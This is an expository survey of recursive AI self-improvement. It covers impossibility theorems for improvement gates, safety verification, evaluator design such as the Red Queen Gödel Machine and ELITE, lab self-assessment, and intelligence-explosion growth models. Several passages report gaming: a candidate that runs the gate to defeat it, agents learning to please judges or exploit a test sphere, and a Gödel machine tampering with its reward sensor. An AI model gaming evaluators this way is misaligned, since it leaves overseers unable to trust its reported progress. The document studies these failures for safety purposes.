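Yudkowsky and Herreshoff proposed two ways to construct an endless sequence of agents in which each can justify starting the next and none falls below a set level of proving power. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) responds with another solution. It adds a notion of assertibility to arithmetic, where a statement is assertible, roughly, if there are good grounds for asserting it. Assertibility obeys weaker rules than truth, so a system can endorse its own reasoning in this weaker sense without being blocked by Löb's theorem.

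*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) changes the logic of knowledge and belief instead. It shows that several logics widely used to model agents in game theory, philosophy and computer science become inconsistent once agents can form sentences like S. It presents two weaker logics that avoid the problem.

Some researchers accept less than certainty. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models*, a probabilistic approach by Christiano and colleagues avoids part of the obstacle. The paper's own construction requires only approximate trust in a successor over a limited period.

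*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* reports a theorem by Demski, Hsia and Rapoport that one kind of ideal agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. The theorem assumes that the agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. No real program does, and an agent that did would gain little from a successor that reasons faster. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that the results by then covered only limited kinds of agent, such as those that look for a good-enough action.

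The obstacle has little direct effect on current self-improving agents, because they rely on tests rather than proofs. It also applies only to a system that tries to prove its own soundness. An outside checker can add the axiom that T is sound and then approve a successor that uses T, though somebody has to decide that the axiom is believable.

### A candidate that consults the gate

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on every fully automatic gate, whether it uses proofs, tests or another model. The paper treats an agent as a program, which scores 1 if it stops and outputs 1 on input 0, and scores 0 otherwise. The gate receives the current program p and a candidate q, and it must always stop and either accept or reject q. A perfect gate would accept q exactly when q has the higher score.

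Let p be a program that outputs 0, so that any candidate that outputs 1 is an improvement. Now let q be a program that does the following:

1. Run the gate on p and q.
2. If the gate accepts q, output 0.
3. If the gate rejects q, output 1.

If the gate accepts q, then q outputs 0 and is no better than p, so the gate has accepted a program that isn't an improvement. If the gate rejects q, then q outputs 1, so the gate has rejected a real improvement. Either way the gate is wrong about q, so no gate that always stops can accept every improvement and nothing else. The argument requires q to run the gate on q's own code. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that such a program exists, for much the same reason that a program can print its own source.

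The same argument works for any score that depends only on how a program behaves, such as its success rate on a benchmark, as long as one possible behaviour scores higher than another.

Much of this follows from Rice's theorem (1953), which says that no procedure can always decide whether a given program has a particular property, if the property concerns what programs do and some programs have it while others lack it. Once p is fixed, "scores higher than p" is such a property, and Moser and colleagues say their result for gates is close to a restatement of the theorem. Their proof adds an explicit candidate that defeats the gate by using the gate's own decision.

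They also extend the result to a task that seems easier. A searcher, which may read the proposer's code, only has to return one improvement whenever the proposer's list contains one, rather than judge every candidate. But the proposer can begin its list with a candidate that outputs 0 if the searcher picks it and 1 if the searcher doesn't, and fill the rest with copies of p. The searcher fails either way, because the first candidate is an improvement only if the searcher doesn't pick it, and nothing else on the list is an improvement.

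### Random and hidden gates

Letting the gate toss coins doesn't avoid this limit, even though q can't compute the results of the tosses in advance. Suppose a random gate always stops and gives the right answer at least two-thirds of the time. Because it always stops, there are only finitely many possible sequences of coin tosses for each pair of programs. A program with no randomness could run the gate on all of them, work out the exact chance of acceptance, and accept q if the chance is at least one-half. That program would be a perfect gate, which the first proof rules out.

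Keeping the gate's code secret is more useful in practice. The candidate that defeats the gate still exists, but a proposer without the code can't construct it directly. Moser and colleagues warn that this protection weakens as a proposer learns to predict the gate from its past decisions. Their theorems don't apply to a gate that consults a person, though people also make mistakes.

### Checking everything within a limit

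The impossibility disappears if the score counts only what a program does within a time limit. Suppose a program must output 1 within T steps, the proposer offers at most B candidates, and it has at most E steps to write each one. A checker can simply run everything, which takes about

(B + 1) × T + B × E steps

It returns the first candidate with a higher bounded score than the current program, or reports that there is none. The trick candidate fails here because it runs the checker inside itself. The checker needs more than T steps, so the candidate can't finish in time and scores 0.

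Moser and colleagues extend this to agents that interact with an environment, if there are fixed limits on the number of steps, the possible actions and observations, and the computing time per step. The checker must also know the exact probability of each observation. It then adds up the results over every possible history. With 20 steps and 10 possible observations at each step, there could be 10^20 histories. Real evaluations run a small sample of these, so luck can again affect the result.

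An agent can get worse even when every change is checked perfectly against a bounded score. Moser and colleagues construct a series of changes that each raise the bounded score but lower the true one. In a six-task version, the bounded score counts the answers the agent gets right within the time limit, and the true score counts all those it would eventually get right.

| Version | Right in time | Right but late | Wrong | Bounded score | True score |
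|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| After one change | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| After two changes | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| After three changes | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each change speeds up one task but makes the program abandon another. The gate measures the bounded score correctly every time, and no candidate queries the gate or attempts to manipulate its measurements.

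The example is extreme because the starting agent is always late. An agent's true score on these tasks can't fall by more than the number of tasks it originally solved late, so the possible loss is small for an agent that does most of its work in time. Moser and colleagues recommend retesting occasionally with a longer time limit, which would expose this loss but not damage to abilities that the tasks don't measure.

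### Safety gates that may make a few mistakes

Demanding a perfect gate is very strict. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, allows some errors and asks whether a system can go on changing safely for ever. Let f be the chance that the gate accepts an unsafe change in a given round, and g the chance that it accepts a safe one. Scrivens requires that

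f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + … is finite

g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + … is infinite

If f stayed at 1%, its total would grow without limit, and a system that kept proposing unsafe changes would almost certainly get one through eventually. The gate therefore has to get stricter over time, but the condition on g rules out doing this by rejecting nearly everything.

Scrivens first considers classifiers, which judge a change from some measured features. The crucial assumption is that safe and unsafe changes overlap in those features, so that a stricter threshold also excludes more of the safe changes. The two chances then obey

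g ≤ C × f^β, with β below 1

where C and β depend on how much the changes overlap. Suppose each change gets a single score, and the scores of safe and unsafe changes follow bell curves one standard deviation apart. One valid choice is then C = 2.7 and β = 2/3. If f falls as 1/n², where n is the number of the round, g can be at most 2.7/n^(4/3). Even over endless rounds, this adds up to less than 10.

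Scrivens proves that, under a condition on the overlap, the total of g is finite whenever f falls at least as fast as 1/n^p for some p above 1. The theorem doesn't cover every schedule that satisfies the first requirement. For example, it doesn't cover f falling as 1/(n ln² n), which also has a finite total, and Scrivens accepts that the best classifier might meet both requirements with that schedule.

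For a fixed number of rounds, Scrivens finds the exact limit for any schedule. This table uses the same bell curves and allows the chances of accepting an unsafe change to add up to 1. The last two columns assume that every proposed change is safe.

| Rounds | Chance of accepting an unsafe change | Chance of accepting a safe change | Safe changes accepted by the best classifier | Safe changes accepted by a verifier that passes half |
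|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 9.2% | 9 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.33% | 33 | 5,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.0087% | 87 | 500,000 |

### Why verifiers do better

A verifier accepts a change only if it can prove that the change is safe, so f is 0 in every round. In a simple example from Scrivens, the starting settings are known to be safe by a margin m, such as controller settings that keep a robot from ever coming within m of an obstacle. If moving the settings by a distance d changes the robot's path by at most L × d, then any settings within a distance m / L of the starting point are also safe, and the verifier accepts only those.

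Scrivens presents verification and classification as fundamentally different, but the comparison also gives the verifier better information. The classifiers receive only features in which safe and unsafe changes overlap, while the verifier gets all the settings and a region around the starting point where every setting is safe. A classifier given the distance from that point as a feature could apply the same rule. The result therefore supports giving a gate better information as much as it supports using proofs.

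Many of the 500,000 accepted changes in the example could be useless or could undo one another, so they shouldn't be counted as 500,000 improvements. They also all lie in one small region around the starting point. To leave that region, the system would need a new starting point with its own proof of safety.

Scrivens tried the method on GPT-2 by altering an add-on with 147,456 adjustable numbers. An altered model counted as safe if its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice the original value. All 50 alterations tested inside the region were safe. But this was not a complete proof, because Scrivens had estimated L from random samples, then multiplied the estimate by five as a precaution. Fifty successes are also compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6%. Of 100 alterations outside the region, only eight were unsafe, so the gate would have rejected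 many harmless changes.

A formula for L that doesn't depend on sampling gave a much smaller region. In a network the size of Qwen-7B, which has about seven billion weights, that region left room for only about two training steps. The results also assume continuous settings such as weights. Scrivens says they may not apply to discrete changes, which include an agent's edits to its own prompts and code.

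### Do the theorems matter in practice?

Moser and colleagues prove that no gate can be right about every possible candidate, but they say this doesn't rule out self-improvement or useful gates. Avoiding only one kind of error is easy, since a gate that rejects everything never makes a false promotion and a gate that accepts everything never misses an improvement.

A gate that accepts only changes with valid proofs is a more useful compromise. If its axioms are true, it never accepts a change that isn't an improvement by the score they define, but Moser and colleagues show that it must miss infinitely many real improvements. To prove that program q is better than program p, it may have to prove that p never stops, and no fixed proof system can do this for every program that runs forever. The gate may also accept infinitely many improvements, so this limit is less serious than it sounds. The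 statistical gate TRUST did well even though it rejected most real improvements.

Schmidhuber dismisses Rice's theorem for a similar reason. The theorem concerns an infinite range of cases, while a real machine meets a limited number of events in its lifetime. His argument is a good answer to the worry that no improvement could ever be proved, but it doesn't make proofs about learned systems easier to find.

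Ordinary candidates don't run the gate inside themselves either. A proposer needs the gate's code to build the exact trick, though it can build a rough version if it can predict the gate's decisions well. Simpler versions can arise without a plan, as when Charles Ofria's evolved programs stopped copying themselves in the test environment. The trick would be impossible if nothing about the gate could influence the candidates, but then the proposer also couldn't learn from which changes had passed. The example with six tasks is more relevant to current agents because it needs only a time limit and a series of ordinary trade-offs.

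### What a machine-checked proof can certify

Moser and colleagues wrote their three main theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. This confirms that the theorems follow from their definitions, but readers still have to judge whether a program's output on the input 0 is a good model of an agent's ability.

Proofs about software have the same scope. They can show that a program meets its specification, as the proof for the CompCert compiler does. A proof that a rewritten file-search tool matches the old one would cover every possible folder, which no number of tests could do.

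"The agent fixes more bugs" is much harder to specify, because nobody can list the bugs that haven't been reported yet. Any formula describing those future bugs is another assumption about the world.

A precise specification can also be the wrong one. A model that predicts text well but gives dangerous advice would satisfy Scrivens's condition for GPT-2. An example axiom in Schmidhuber's paper adds 3 to the total reward whenever two particular input bits are both 1. A Gödel machine with that axiom might prove that it should tamper with the sensor that supplies those bits. The rule that protects its utility function wouldn't prevent this, because the tampering would leave the function unchanged.

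Proofs are better suited to showing that a change stays within set limits than to showing that it is an improvement. "The new code never writes to the folder that holds the tests" is a precise statement, and if the code is simple enough, a computer could check a proof of it before the change took effect. The specification and the proof checker would need the same protection as the tests.

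## Must the evaluator stay outside the loop?

Tests and proof checkers need protection from the systems they judge, as Lenat found with Eurisko. Most researchers since then have kept the whole evaluator fixed and outside the loop, but two recent systems are exceptions. The Red Queen Gödel Machine replaces its evaluators while it improves itself, and ELITE improves itself without using task results.

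### Why keep it outside, and why not

A fixed outside evaluator applies the same standard to every version, so people can compare a score from round 1 with one from round 50. If the evaluator changes too, a rising score may mean only that the evaluator has become more generous. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, call this criterion drift. They also give a formula for what happens when an auditor makes some of the same mistakes as the judge inside the loop:

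measured gain − true gain = λ × (rise in the judge's bias)

The bias is how much the judge overrates the system's work, and λ is the share of that bias that the auditor also has. Suppose the loop produces work that the judge overrates by 20 points more than before. If the auditor shares half the bias (λ = 0.5), the audit will overstate the improvement by 10 points on average. Fresh test tasks don't remove this error, because it comes from the auditor's grading.

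In a self-play experiment that Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe, a model trained on its own judgements. The share of answers its judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, but the model's accuracy on a hidden check against the correct answers stayed at 20%. Judges from other model families and a strict panel of three judges also accepted many of the wrong answers. Using another company's model as the auditor therefore doesn't guarantee that λ is zero.

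The first argument against a fixed evaluator is that it becomes less useful as the agent improves. University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) explains that improvement slows or stalls once an agent has learned everything a fixed test can distinguish. In one experiment, an AI system wrote scientific papers for a fixed AI reviewer, which eventually accepted all 75 papers in the validation set, so a later writer could not have scored higher even with much better papers.

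Many tasks also have no benchmark. Researchers have collections of old papers with human reviewers' decisions, but these don't include decisions on new papers written by an agent. Where tests exist, they can be slow. In the November 2026 comparison of coding agents, the Darwin Gödel Machine took 43 hours, while ELITE finished in under five hours without attempting any benchmark tasks.

An evaluator outside the loop can still be wrong. Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite a robotics project in which new skills repeatedly passed their tests, yet the robot never succeeded at its target task in 123 rounds. The test for reaching an object accepted any position within a sphere around it, and the agent learned to stop on the sphere's surface. People had to repair the system about twice for every skill it accepted.

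### From proof checkers to self-assessment

The July 2026 survey of 1,250 papers by Chen and colleagues ranks evaluators by how far a loop can rely on them.

| Evaluator | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verifier | Proof checkers, type systems | Applies to few tasks |
| Running the work | Tests, compilers, benchmarks | Wrong work can pass, and agents eventually game a fixed benchmark |
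| Learned judge | Reward models, language models as judges | Limited by its own competence, and agents can learn to please it |
| The model's opinion of itself | Its confidence, or agreement among its own answers | The easiest to game |

Evaluators lower in the table are less reliable but can handle a wider range of tasks. According to the survey, the self-improvement demonstrated with them is also weaker. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, for example, relied on evaluators from the top two rows.

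Chen and colleagues call this a qualitative pattern, "not a measured law". Part of the pattern may arise because it includes only "demonstrated" improvements. A good evaluator helps a system improve, but it also helps researchers show that the system has improved. An agent might get better at writing essays, for example, without anyone being able to prove it.

The survey also cites the Mirror Loop experiment, which tested the bottom row more directly. Models from three companies criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds with no outside information. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55%, as the models increasingly reworded what they already had. A single outside check in the third round made it rise again. The experiment measured how much the work changed, not how good it was, but a loop can't improve its work if it has stopped changing it.

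The ranking assumes that people have already chosen the right target. A proof checker can confirm any number of theorems that nobody needs. Chen and colleagues call the general problem frame lock-in, and they note that a closed loop cannot detect it because every measurement it makes assumes the target is right.

### Models that reward themselves

In 2024, Weizhe Yuan and colleagues trained a language model on its own judgements. The model wrote several answers to each instruction, graded them, and learned to prefer the answers it had graded highly. Over three rounds, it got better at following instructions and at grading. However, the main evidence that its answers improved came from another language model. The answers had also grown longer, and language models tend to rate longer answers higher when judging.

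Self-judgement can therefore help, at least for a while. Chen and colleagues describe a later method in which a model answered unlabelled questions and discarded the solutions it judged wrong. Training on the rest improved its mathematics, science and programming. A model can often recognise a mistake it sometimes makes, so filtering can make its good answers more frequent. Filtering can't remove mistakes the model judges to be correct.

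Learned judges also get less reliable as a system optimises for their scores. The survey cites work by Leo Gao and colleagues in which true quality first rose with the judge's score, then fell as the system began to exploit the judge's errors. A judge that agreed well with people at the start may agree with them much less about the answers the system has learned to write.

Training on self-generated data can damage a model even when no judge is involved. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues found that models trained repeatedly on their own output lose the rare parts of what they had learned and then degenerate. For example, suppose something appears in one document in 1,000, and a model writes 1,000 documents to train its successor. The chance that none of them contains it is 0.999^1,000, or 37%. In that case, the successor learns nothing about it and can't pass it on.

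In self-play, one copy of a model sets problems and another solves them. This works very well when a program can check the answers, but the problem-setter tends to settle on a narrow range of problems that earn it a reward. The solver then runs out of new things to learn. One study in the survey concludes that such loops collapse unless people control both what enters the training data and what ties the reward to reality.

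Other researchers think collapse is an engineering problem, and they have kept some loops stable by managing the data carefully. Both views can be right, because purely closed loops degrade but developers can nearly always add some outside information. Chen and colleagues say nobody yet knows how little outside information is enough to prevent collapse.

### An evaluator that has to earn its place

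The Red Queen Gödel Machine takes its name from the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, which holds that each species must keep adapting because its competitors do too. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, kept the lineage search of the Huxley-Gödel Machine but let the evaluators evolve along with the agents. The search is divided into epochs:

1. At the start of an epoch, the system freezes its current evaluator, which then grades every agent until the epoch ends.
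2. Meanwhile, the search edits both the agents and possible new evaluators. It scores these challengers on a fixed set of examples with human or objective labels, such as papers that reviewers accepted or rejected.
3. At the end of the epoch, a challenger replaces the evaluator only if it has a higher score on those labels. The current evaluator wins ties.
4. If there is a replacement, the system erases every score that depended on the old evaluator. It keeps the agents themselves and any scores from ordinary tests.

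The third step uses a cautious score that allows for luck:

cautious score = 5th percentile of Beta(1 + right answers, 1 + wrong answers)

The Beta distribution describes which true success rates are plausible given the results so far. A challenger that gets 9 of 10 examples right receives a cautious score of about 64%, while one that gets 80 of 100 right receives about 73%, so the second would win despite its lower raw success rate. Using the cautious score makes a false promotion less likely, but the system reuses the same labels at every checkpoint, so some evaluators could still win by fitting those particular examples.

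The fourth step prevents criterion drift within the search. An agent that got 18 of 20 papers past a lenient reviewer is not necessarily better than one that got 12 of 20 past a strict one. When the researchers skipped the erasure, replacements stopped and the search kept returning to the same agents.

### What changing the evaluator gained

Iacob and colleagues compared their system, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, with a similar search whose evaluators stayed fixed. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 long programming tasks, both searches used the benchmark's own tests, and the Red Queen Gödel Machine added an evolving code reviewer. Its best agent solved 23 of the 28 held-out tasks (82.1%), and the fixed-evaluator agent solved 21 (75.0%). With so few tasks, a difference of two could easily be luck.

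It is also unclear how much the reviewer's verdicts helped. The system had replaced the reviewer three times by the time the search produced the winning agent. But every reviewer before the final one accepted more than 80% of the patches that failed the tests, so their verdicts gave the search almost no information. The final reviewer was much better at rejecting bad patches, though it also rejected most of the good ones. Evolving a reviewer may have helped in another way, because 83% of the accepted code changes affected code that the reviewer and the programmer shared.

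The approach was more useful for writing papers, where no test was available. Each search produced a writer, which wrote 100 papers, and four AI reviewers judged them.

| Reviewer | Writer from fixed-evaluator search | Red Queen writer, similar search cost | Best Red Queen writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sakana AI's reviewer | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| HyperAgents' reviewer | 12% | 43% | 40% |
| Reviewer from fixed-evaluator search | 64% | 81% | 86% |
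| Red Queen reviewer | 10% | 29% | 31% |
| Average acceptance | 21.8% | 38.8% | 40.5% |

The best writer took about five times as much searching as the fixed-evaluator writer, but most of the gain had already appeared with a similar amount of searching. The gain also doesn't depend on the system's own reviewer, since without that reviewer the average still rises from about 26% to 44%. In the matching experiment on mathematical proofs, the improvement did depend on the system's own grader. The best Red Queen prover scored 4.33 out of 7 against 4.07 for a human-designed one, but without that grader the scores were 4.03 and 4.08.

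The paper-writing result shows that the writer learned to satisfy several AI reviewers, including some it had not trained against. No person judged the papers, so the result doesn't show that the science improved. The reviewers also disagreed about the same papers, accepting anywhere from 5% to 86% of those by the best writer.

### Correcting a lenient reviewer

The reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted 45% of a set of human-written papers but 64% to 86% of the AI-written ones. To correct this, Iacob and colleagues collected the AI-written papers that a since-replaced reviewer had accepted and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. Half of a reviewer's score came from accepting papers that people had accepted, a quarter from rejecting papers that people had rejected, and a quarter from rejecting the AI-written papers.

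The resulting reviewer accepted 32% of the human-written papers and 29% to 31% of the Red Queen writers' papers. People had accepted half of the human-written papers, so the reviewer had become too strict with those as well. Its agreement with the human decisions fell from 84% to 80%.

Equal acceptance rates would be the right target only if the AI-written papers were about as good as the human ones, and nobody had checked whether they were. The researchers assumed that every AI-written paper the old reviewer had accepted deserved rejection. That may be a sensible correction for a known bias, but it was a human decision about the standard, not something the system discovered.

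### What stays fixed

The Red Queen Gödel Machine puts the evaluator inside the loop but keeps the means of judging the evaluator outside. Agents can edit their own instructions, the reviewers and the part that proposes changes, but not the labels, the code that calculates scores or the rule for replacing an evaluator. They also never see the results on the labels used to decide whether to replace an evaluator.

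The labels also limit how far the evaluators can improve. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators can drift if the labels are poor, and that even good labels confine them to the judgements those labels contain. If human reviewers tended to reject unfamiliar ideas, an evaluator that learned to accept good ones would lose points. People would have to supply new labels or another objective to correct that.

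Other projects are less careful. Of 90 studies that described their own systems as recursively self-improving, Chen, Zhu and Zheng found 14 in which the system changed its own evaluator, scoring criteria or tests. Eight of those reported no fixed outside reference against which to check the changes. An AI assistant did much of the classification and people checked only part of it, so these counts are approximate.

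### ELITE: improvement without test results

ELITE is the strongest counterexample to the view that a loop needs outside test results. In each of up to ten rounds, it improves a coding agent as follows:

1. A language model reads the agent's source code and proposes seven improvements, each aimed at a specific weakness.
2. The agent makes each change separately, starting from the same parent, which produces seven children.
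3. Fixed scripts discard any child that doesn't compile, can't load its tools or has changed files it should not touch.
4. The agent reads the surviving changes, decides which ones work well together, and writes a single new version that combines them.
5. Stricter scripts run the new version through a few predefined situations. If it fails, ELITE keeps the parent.

One round shows why reading the code can be enough. The agent's tool for running commands didn't report whether a command had failed, and it froze when the output was long. Two children each fixed one of these faults, and ELITE combined their fixes. The new tool returned all 100,000 lines of a test command's output, along with its error code. A good programmer wouldn't need to run a benchmark to expect this to help.

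Ren and colleagues tested the finished agents on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro and 50 from each of two other benchmarks, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the model.

| Version | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |
| Keep the child with the best test score | 91.7% | 70.0% | 62.0% |
| ELITE without the fixed checks | 59.4% | 51.3% | 45.3% |

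The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 86.7% on the SWE-bench Pro tasks that had guided its search, but got slightly worse on the other two benchmarks. The Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 88.3% on the tasks that had guided its search and improved only slightly on the other two benchmarks. ELITE improved on all three. The difference may arise because selecting by test scores favours changes that suit the tested tasks. In the version in the third row, the system tested all seven children on 30 of the SWE-bench Pro tasks and kept the best instead of combining their changes. It did better on SWE-bench Pro but worse elsewhere, which fits this explanation. That version had only one run, so the evidence is only suggestive.

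The ranking of SWE-bench Pro scores is too close to call. For a score of 85.6% on 60 tasks, the usual estimate of sampling error is

√(0.856 × 0.144 / 60) = 4.5 percentage points

so the 95% range is about nine points either way. One task is worth 1.7 points, and ELITE trails the other two methods by less than two tasks. All three averages come from three runs on the same tasks, which removes some of the noise but can't show how the methods would rank on different tasks. ELITE's own gain over the starting agent is equivalent to about 15 tasks, far too many to explain by luck.

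### What ELITE still takes from outside

Without its fixed checks, ELITE's average over the three benchmarks fell to 52.0%, well below the starting agent's 62.7% (last row of the table). The checks test only whether an agent still works as an agent, not how well it programs. For example, one rejected version had used its tools in the wrong order, and another had made too many calls. If a loop accepts a broken agent, that agent makes the next change, so one mistake can ruin every later round.

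The checks could not detect when an agent still worked but had got worse. Ren and colleagues later tested each version from one run and found that two of the five accepted updates had lowered the SWE-bench Pro score. Because the checks missed these drops, ELITE continued from the weaker versions. The run still ended well ahead, but a longer one might have more trouble once the obvious faults were fixed and the remaining choices depended on how the agent behaved on real tasks.

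ELITE is therefore only a partial exception to the survey's pattern. It makes large gains while using a model's opinion, which is near the bottom of the ranking, to decide what to keep. But it combines that opinion with checks that run the code, and models already know a great deal about what good code looks like. There is less reason to expect the same result where a model's judgement is poor.

The researchers also needed outside tests to learn that ELITE had worked. Its own records show that the agent compiled, passed its checks and contained changes the model judged useful, but the version whose score fell could have produced the same records. Keeping test results out of the loop saved time, may have reduced overfitting, and kept the benchmarks uncontaminated for the final measurement. ELITE therefore supports moving tests from inside the loop to the end, but not removing them.

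### When a laboratory judges its own models

An AI company that tests its own models resembles a loop with an internal judge. Its staff are usually harder to fool than a reward model, and they know the system better than anyone else. But they may share the assumptions behind its training, and the company has a financial interest in the result. An outside evaluator is useful if its mistakes and interests differ from the company's.

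METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm by acting against their developers' intentions. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but it attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or training.

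That difference matters more than the agreement. If a model is safe mainly because it isn't capable enough to do much harm, each successful round of self-improvement weakens the reason for thinking it safe. A reader who saw only the shared conclusion would also have missed that METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

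METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version. These examples led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider with only the published report could not have reached that conclusion, so independence is of limited use without access. But if a company can choose who sees its private evidence, evaluators have a reason to stay on good terms with it.

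In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law to make such checks compulsory. It would require the leading laboratories to assess risks, accept outside testing and have evaluators working inside the company. The government could block risky training. Laboratories would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

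The wait would put a check on recursive self-improvement by giving people time to test a new model before it influenced its successor. Without a standard set in advance, though, it would only delay the same decision. The Red Queen Gödel Machine sets one by specifying which labels a new evaluator must do better on and what happens if it doesn't. Anthropic is itself trying a shorter wait of 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research.

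David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term describes regulation that ends up serving the companies it is supposed to control. The suspicion has some basis, because the plan comes from a company it would regulate, and large companies can afford assessments and resident evaluators more easily than small ones.

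The objection is strongest against letting the leading laboratories write the tests or choose the testers. It doesn't show that a laboratory can reliably judge its own models. A law could address much of the objection by exempting smaller developers, having someone other than the laboratories appoint and pay the evaluators, and guaranteeing those evaluators access to the private evidence.

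## Would improvements compound, or would compute and experiments hold them back?

A compulsory wait before a new model helps to build the next one would matter most if each generation sped up the work on its successor. Good expected this to happen. The argument in his 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, is very short:

1. An ultraintelligent machine would far surpass any person at every intellectual activity.
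2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

Statement 3 is reasonable, since people would have built the first such machine and it would be a better designer than they are. But statement 4 doesn't follow, because the ability to design a better machine doesn't determine how much better the new machine will be or how long the work will take. If the gains from one machine to the next were 10 points, then 5, then 2.5, halving each time, every machine would design a better one, but the total gain would never reach 20 points.

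### Chalmers, Yudkowsky and Hanson

The philosopher David Chalmers tried to fill this gap in *The Singularity* (2010). He argued that human-level AI would lead to AI more intelligent than any person, and then to AI as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. To get from one stage to the next, he assumed that the ability to design intelligent systems increases in proportion to intelligence. He pointed out that the difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person was fairly small, yet Turing helped to invent the computer.

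That example shows that talent matters, but not that its returns stay constant, because Turing worked when the field was new and someone equally able might achieve less today. Chalmers accepted that diminishing returns could defeat the argument. He also allowed decades for the last stage, so he was not committed to a sudden jump.

In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that people had built up knowledge and tools for thousands of years with brains whose design hardly changed. An AI that redesigned itself would improve its own ability to make improvements, so he thought the past pace of progress would be a poor guide. He compared this to a nuclear pile, where the reaction dies out if each splitting atom causes slightly less than one other to split on average, and grows if it causes slightly more than one. He thought a single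 project could cross that threshold and quickly outgrow the rest of the world.

Hanson agreed that AI could greatly speed up economic growth, as farming and industry had done, but he didn't expect one project to take most of the gains. He thought most progress comes from many small improvements by different groups, which copy and trade with one another. He also thought insights that improve everything at once are rare, so he expected a system working alone to improve itself would soon fall behind the many systems that were improving one another.

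Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about both how fast progress would become and how concentrated it would be. Hanson could be right that many companies would share the gains even if Yudkowsky were right about the speed. The economic models that researchers now use are mostly about speed.

### The standard growth model

Economists have an equation for how research produces new ideas. Applied to AI software, it is

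growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is software efficiency, or how much AI work a fixed set of chips can do, R is research effort, and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress. It is usually below 1, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some work. The exponent β measures how quickly further improvements get harder to find. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses an equation of this form for technology in general.

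Now suppose AI does all the research on fixed hardware. If A doubles, the same chips can do twice as much research, so R grows in step with A and the equation becomes

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

Progress speeds up if λ is greater than β and slows down if λ is smaller. In the table, β is set to 1 and the first doubling of A is assumed to take 12 months.

| | λ = 1.2 | λ = 1 | λ = 0.7 |
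|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling, compared with the last | 13% less time | Same time | 23% more time |
| Tenth doubling | 3.4 months | 12 months | 78 months |
| All ten doublings | 5.8 years | 10 years | 30 years |

In the last column, every version of the software helps produce a better one and the improvement never stops, but there is no explosion. In the λ = 1.2 column, efficiency would become infinite after 7.7 years. That can't happen, so some limit missing from the model would have to stop the process first.

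A λ of 1.2 may look too high if researchers duplicate work, but λ = 0.7 with β = 0.5 would give the same times. Whether progress explodes or fizzles depends on whether the ratio r = λ / β is above 1. This threshold is similar to Yudkowsky's nuclear threshold, except that people can try to estimate r.

The model also assumes that AI can do every part of the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) drops this assumption and distinguishes between better software letting the same chips do more AI research and better software shrinking the share of tasks that only people can do. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, the whole job would go at most ten times faster, however many copies of the AI were running. Agents are still well short of 90%. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that they completed 46% of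 the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October.

### Estimating the returns to research

If A has been growing at a steady rate, the extra research effort must have just offset the increasing difficulty, so λ times the growth rate of R equals β times the growth rate of A. Rearranging this gives a way to measure r from past data:

r = growth rate of A / growth rate of R

The numerator of this fraction is fairly well known. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of how quickly software improvements reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance. The research group Epoch AI found that the computing power needed halves about every eight months, Amodei guessed that efficiency improves about fourfold a year, and the third estimate was about threefold a year.

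The denominator, which measures growth in research effort, is much less certain. If efficiency triples each year while research effort doubles, r is ln 3 / ln 2, or about 1.6, which means an explosion. If effort quadruples instead, r is about 0.8 and progress fizzles out. Research effort includes the number of researchers, how good they are and perhaps the computing power they use, so people can easily disagree about which growth rate is closer to the truth.

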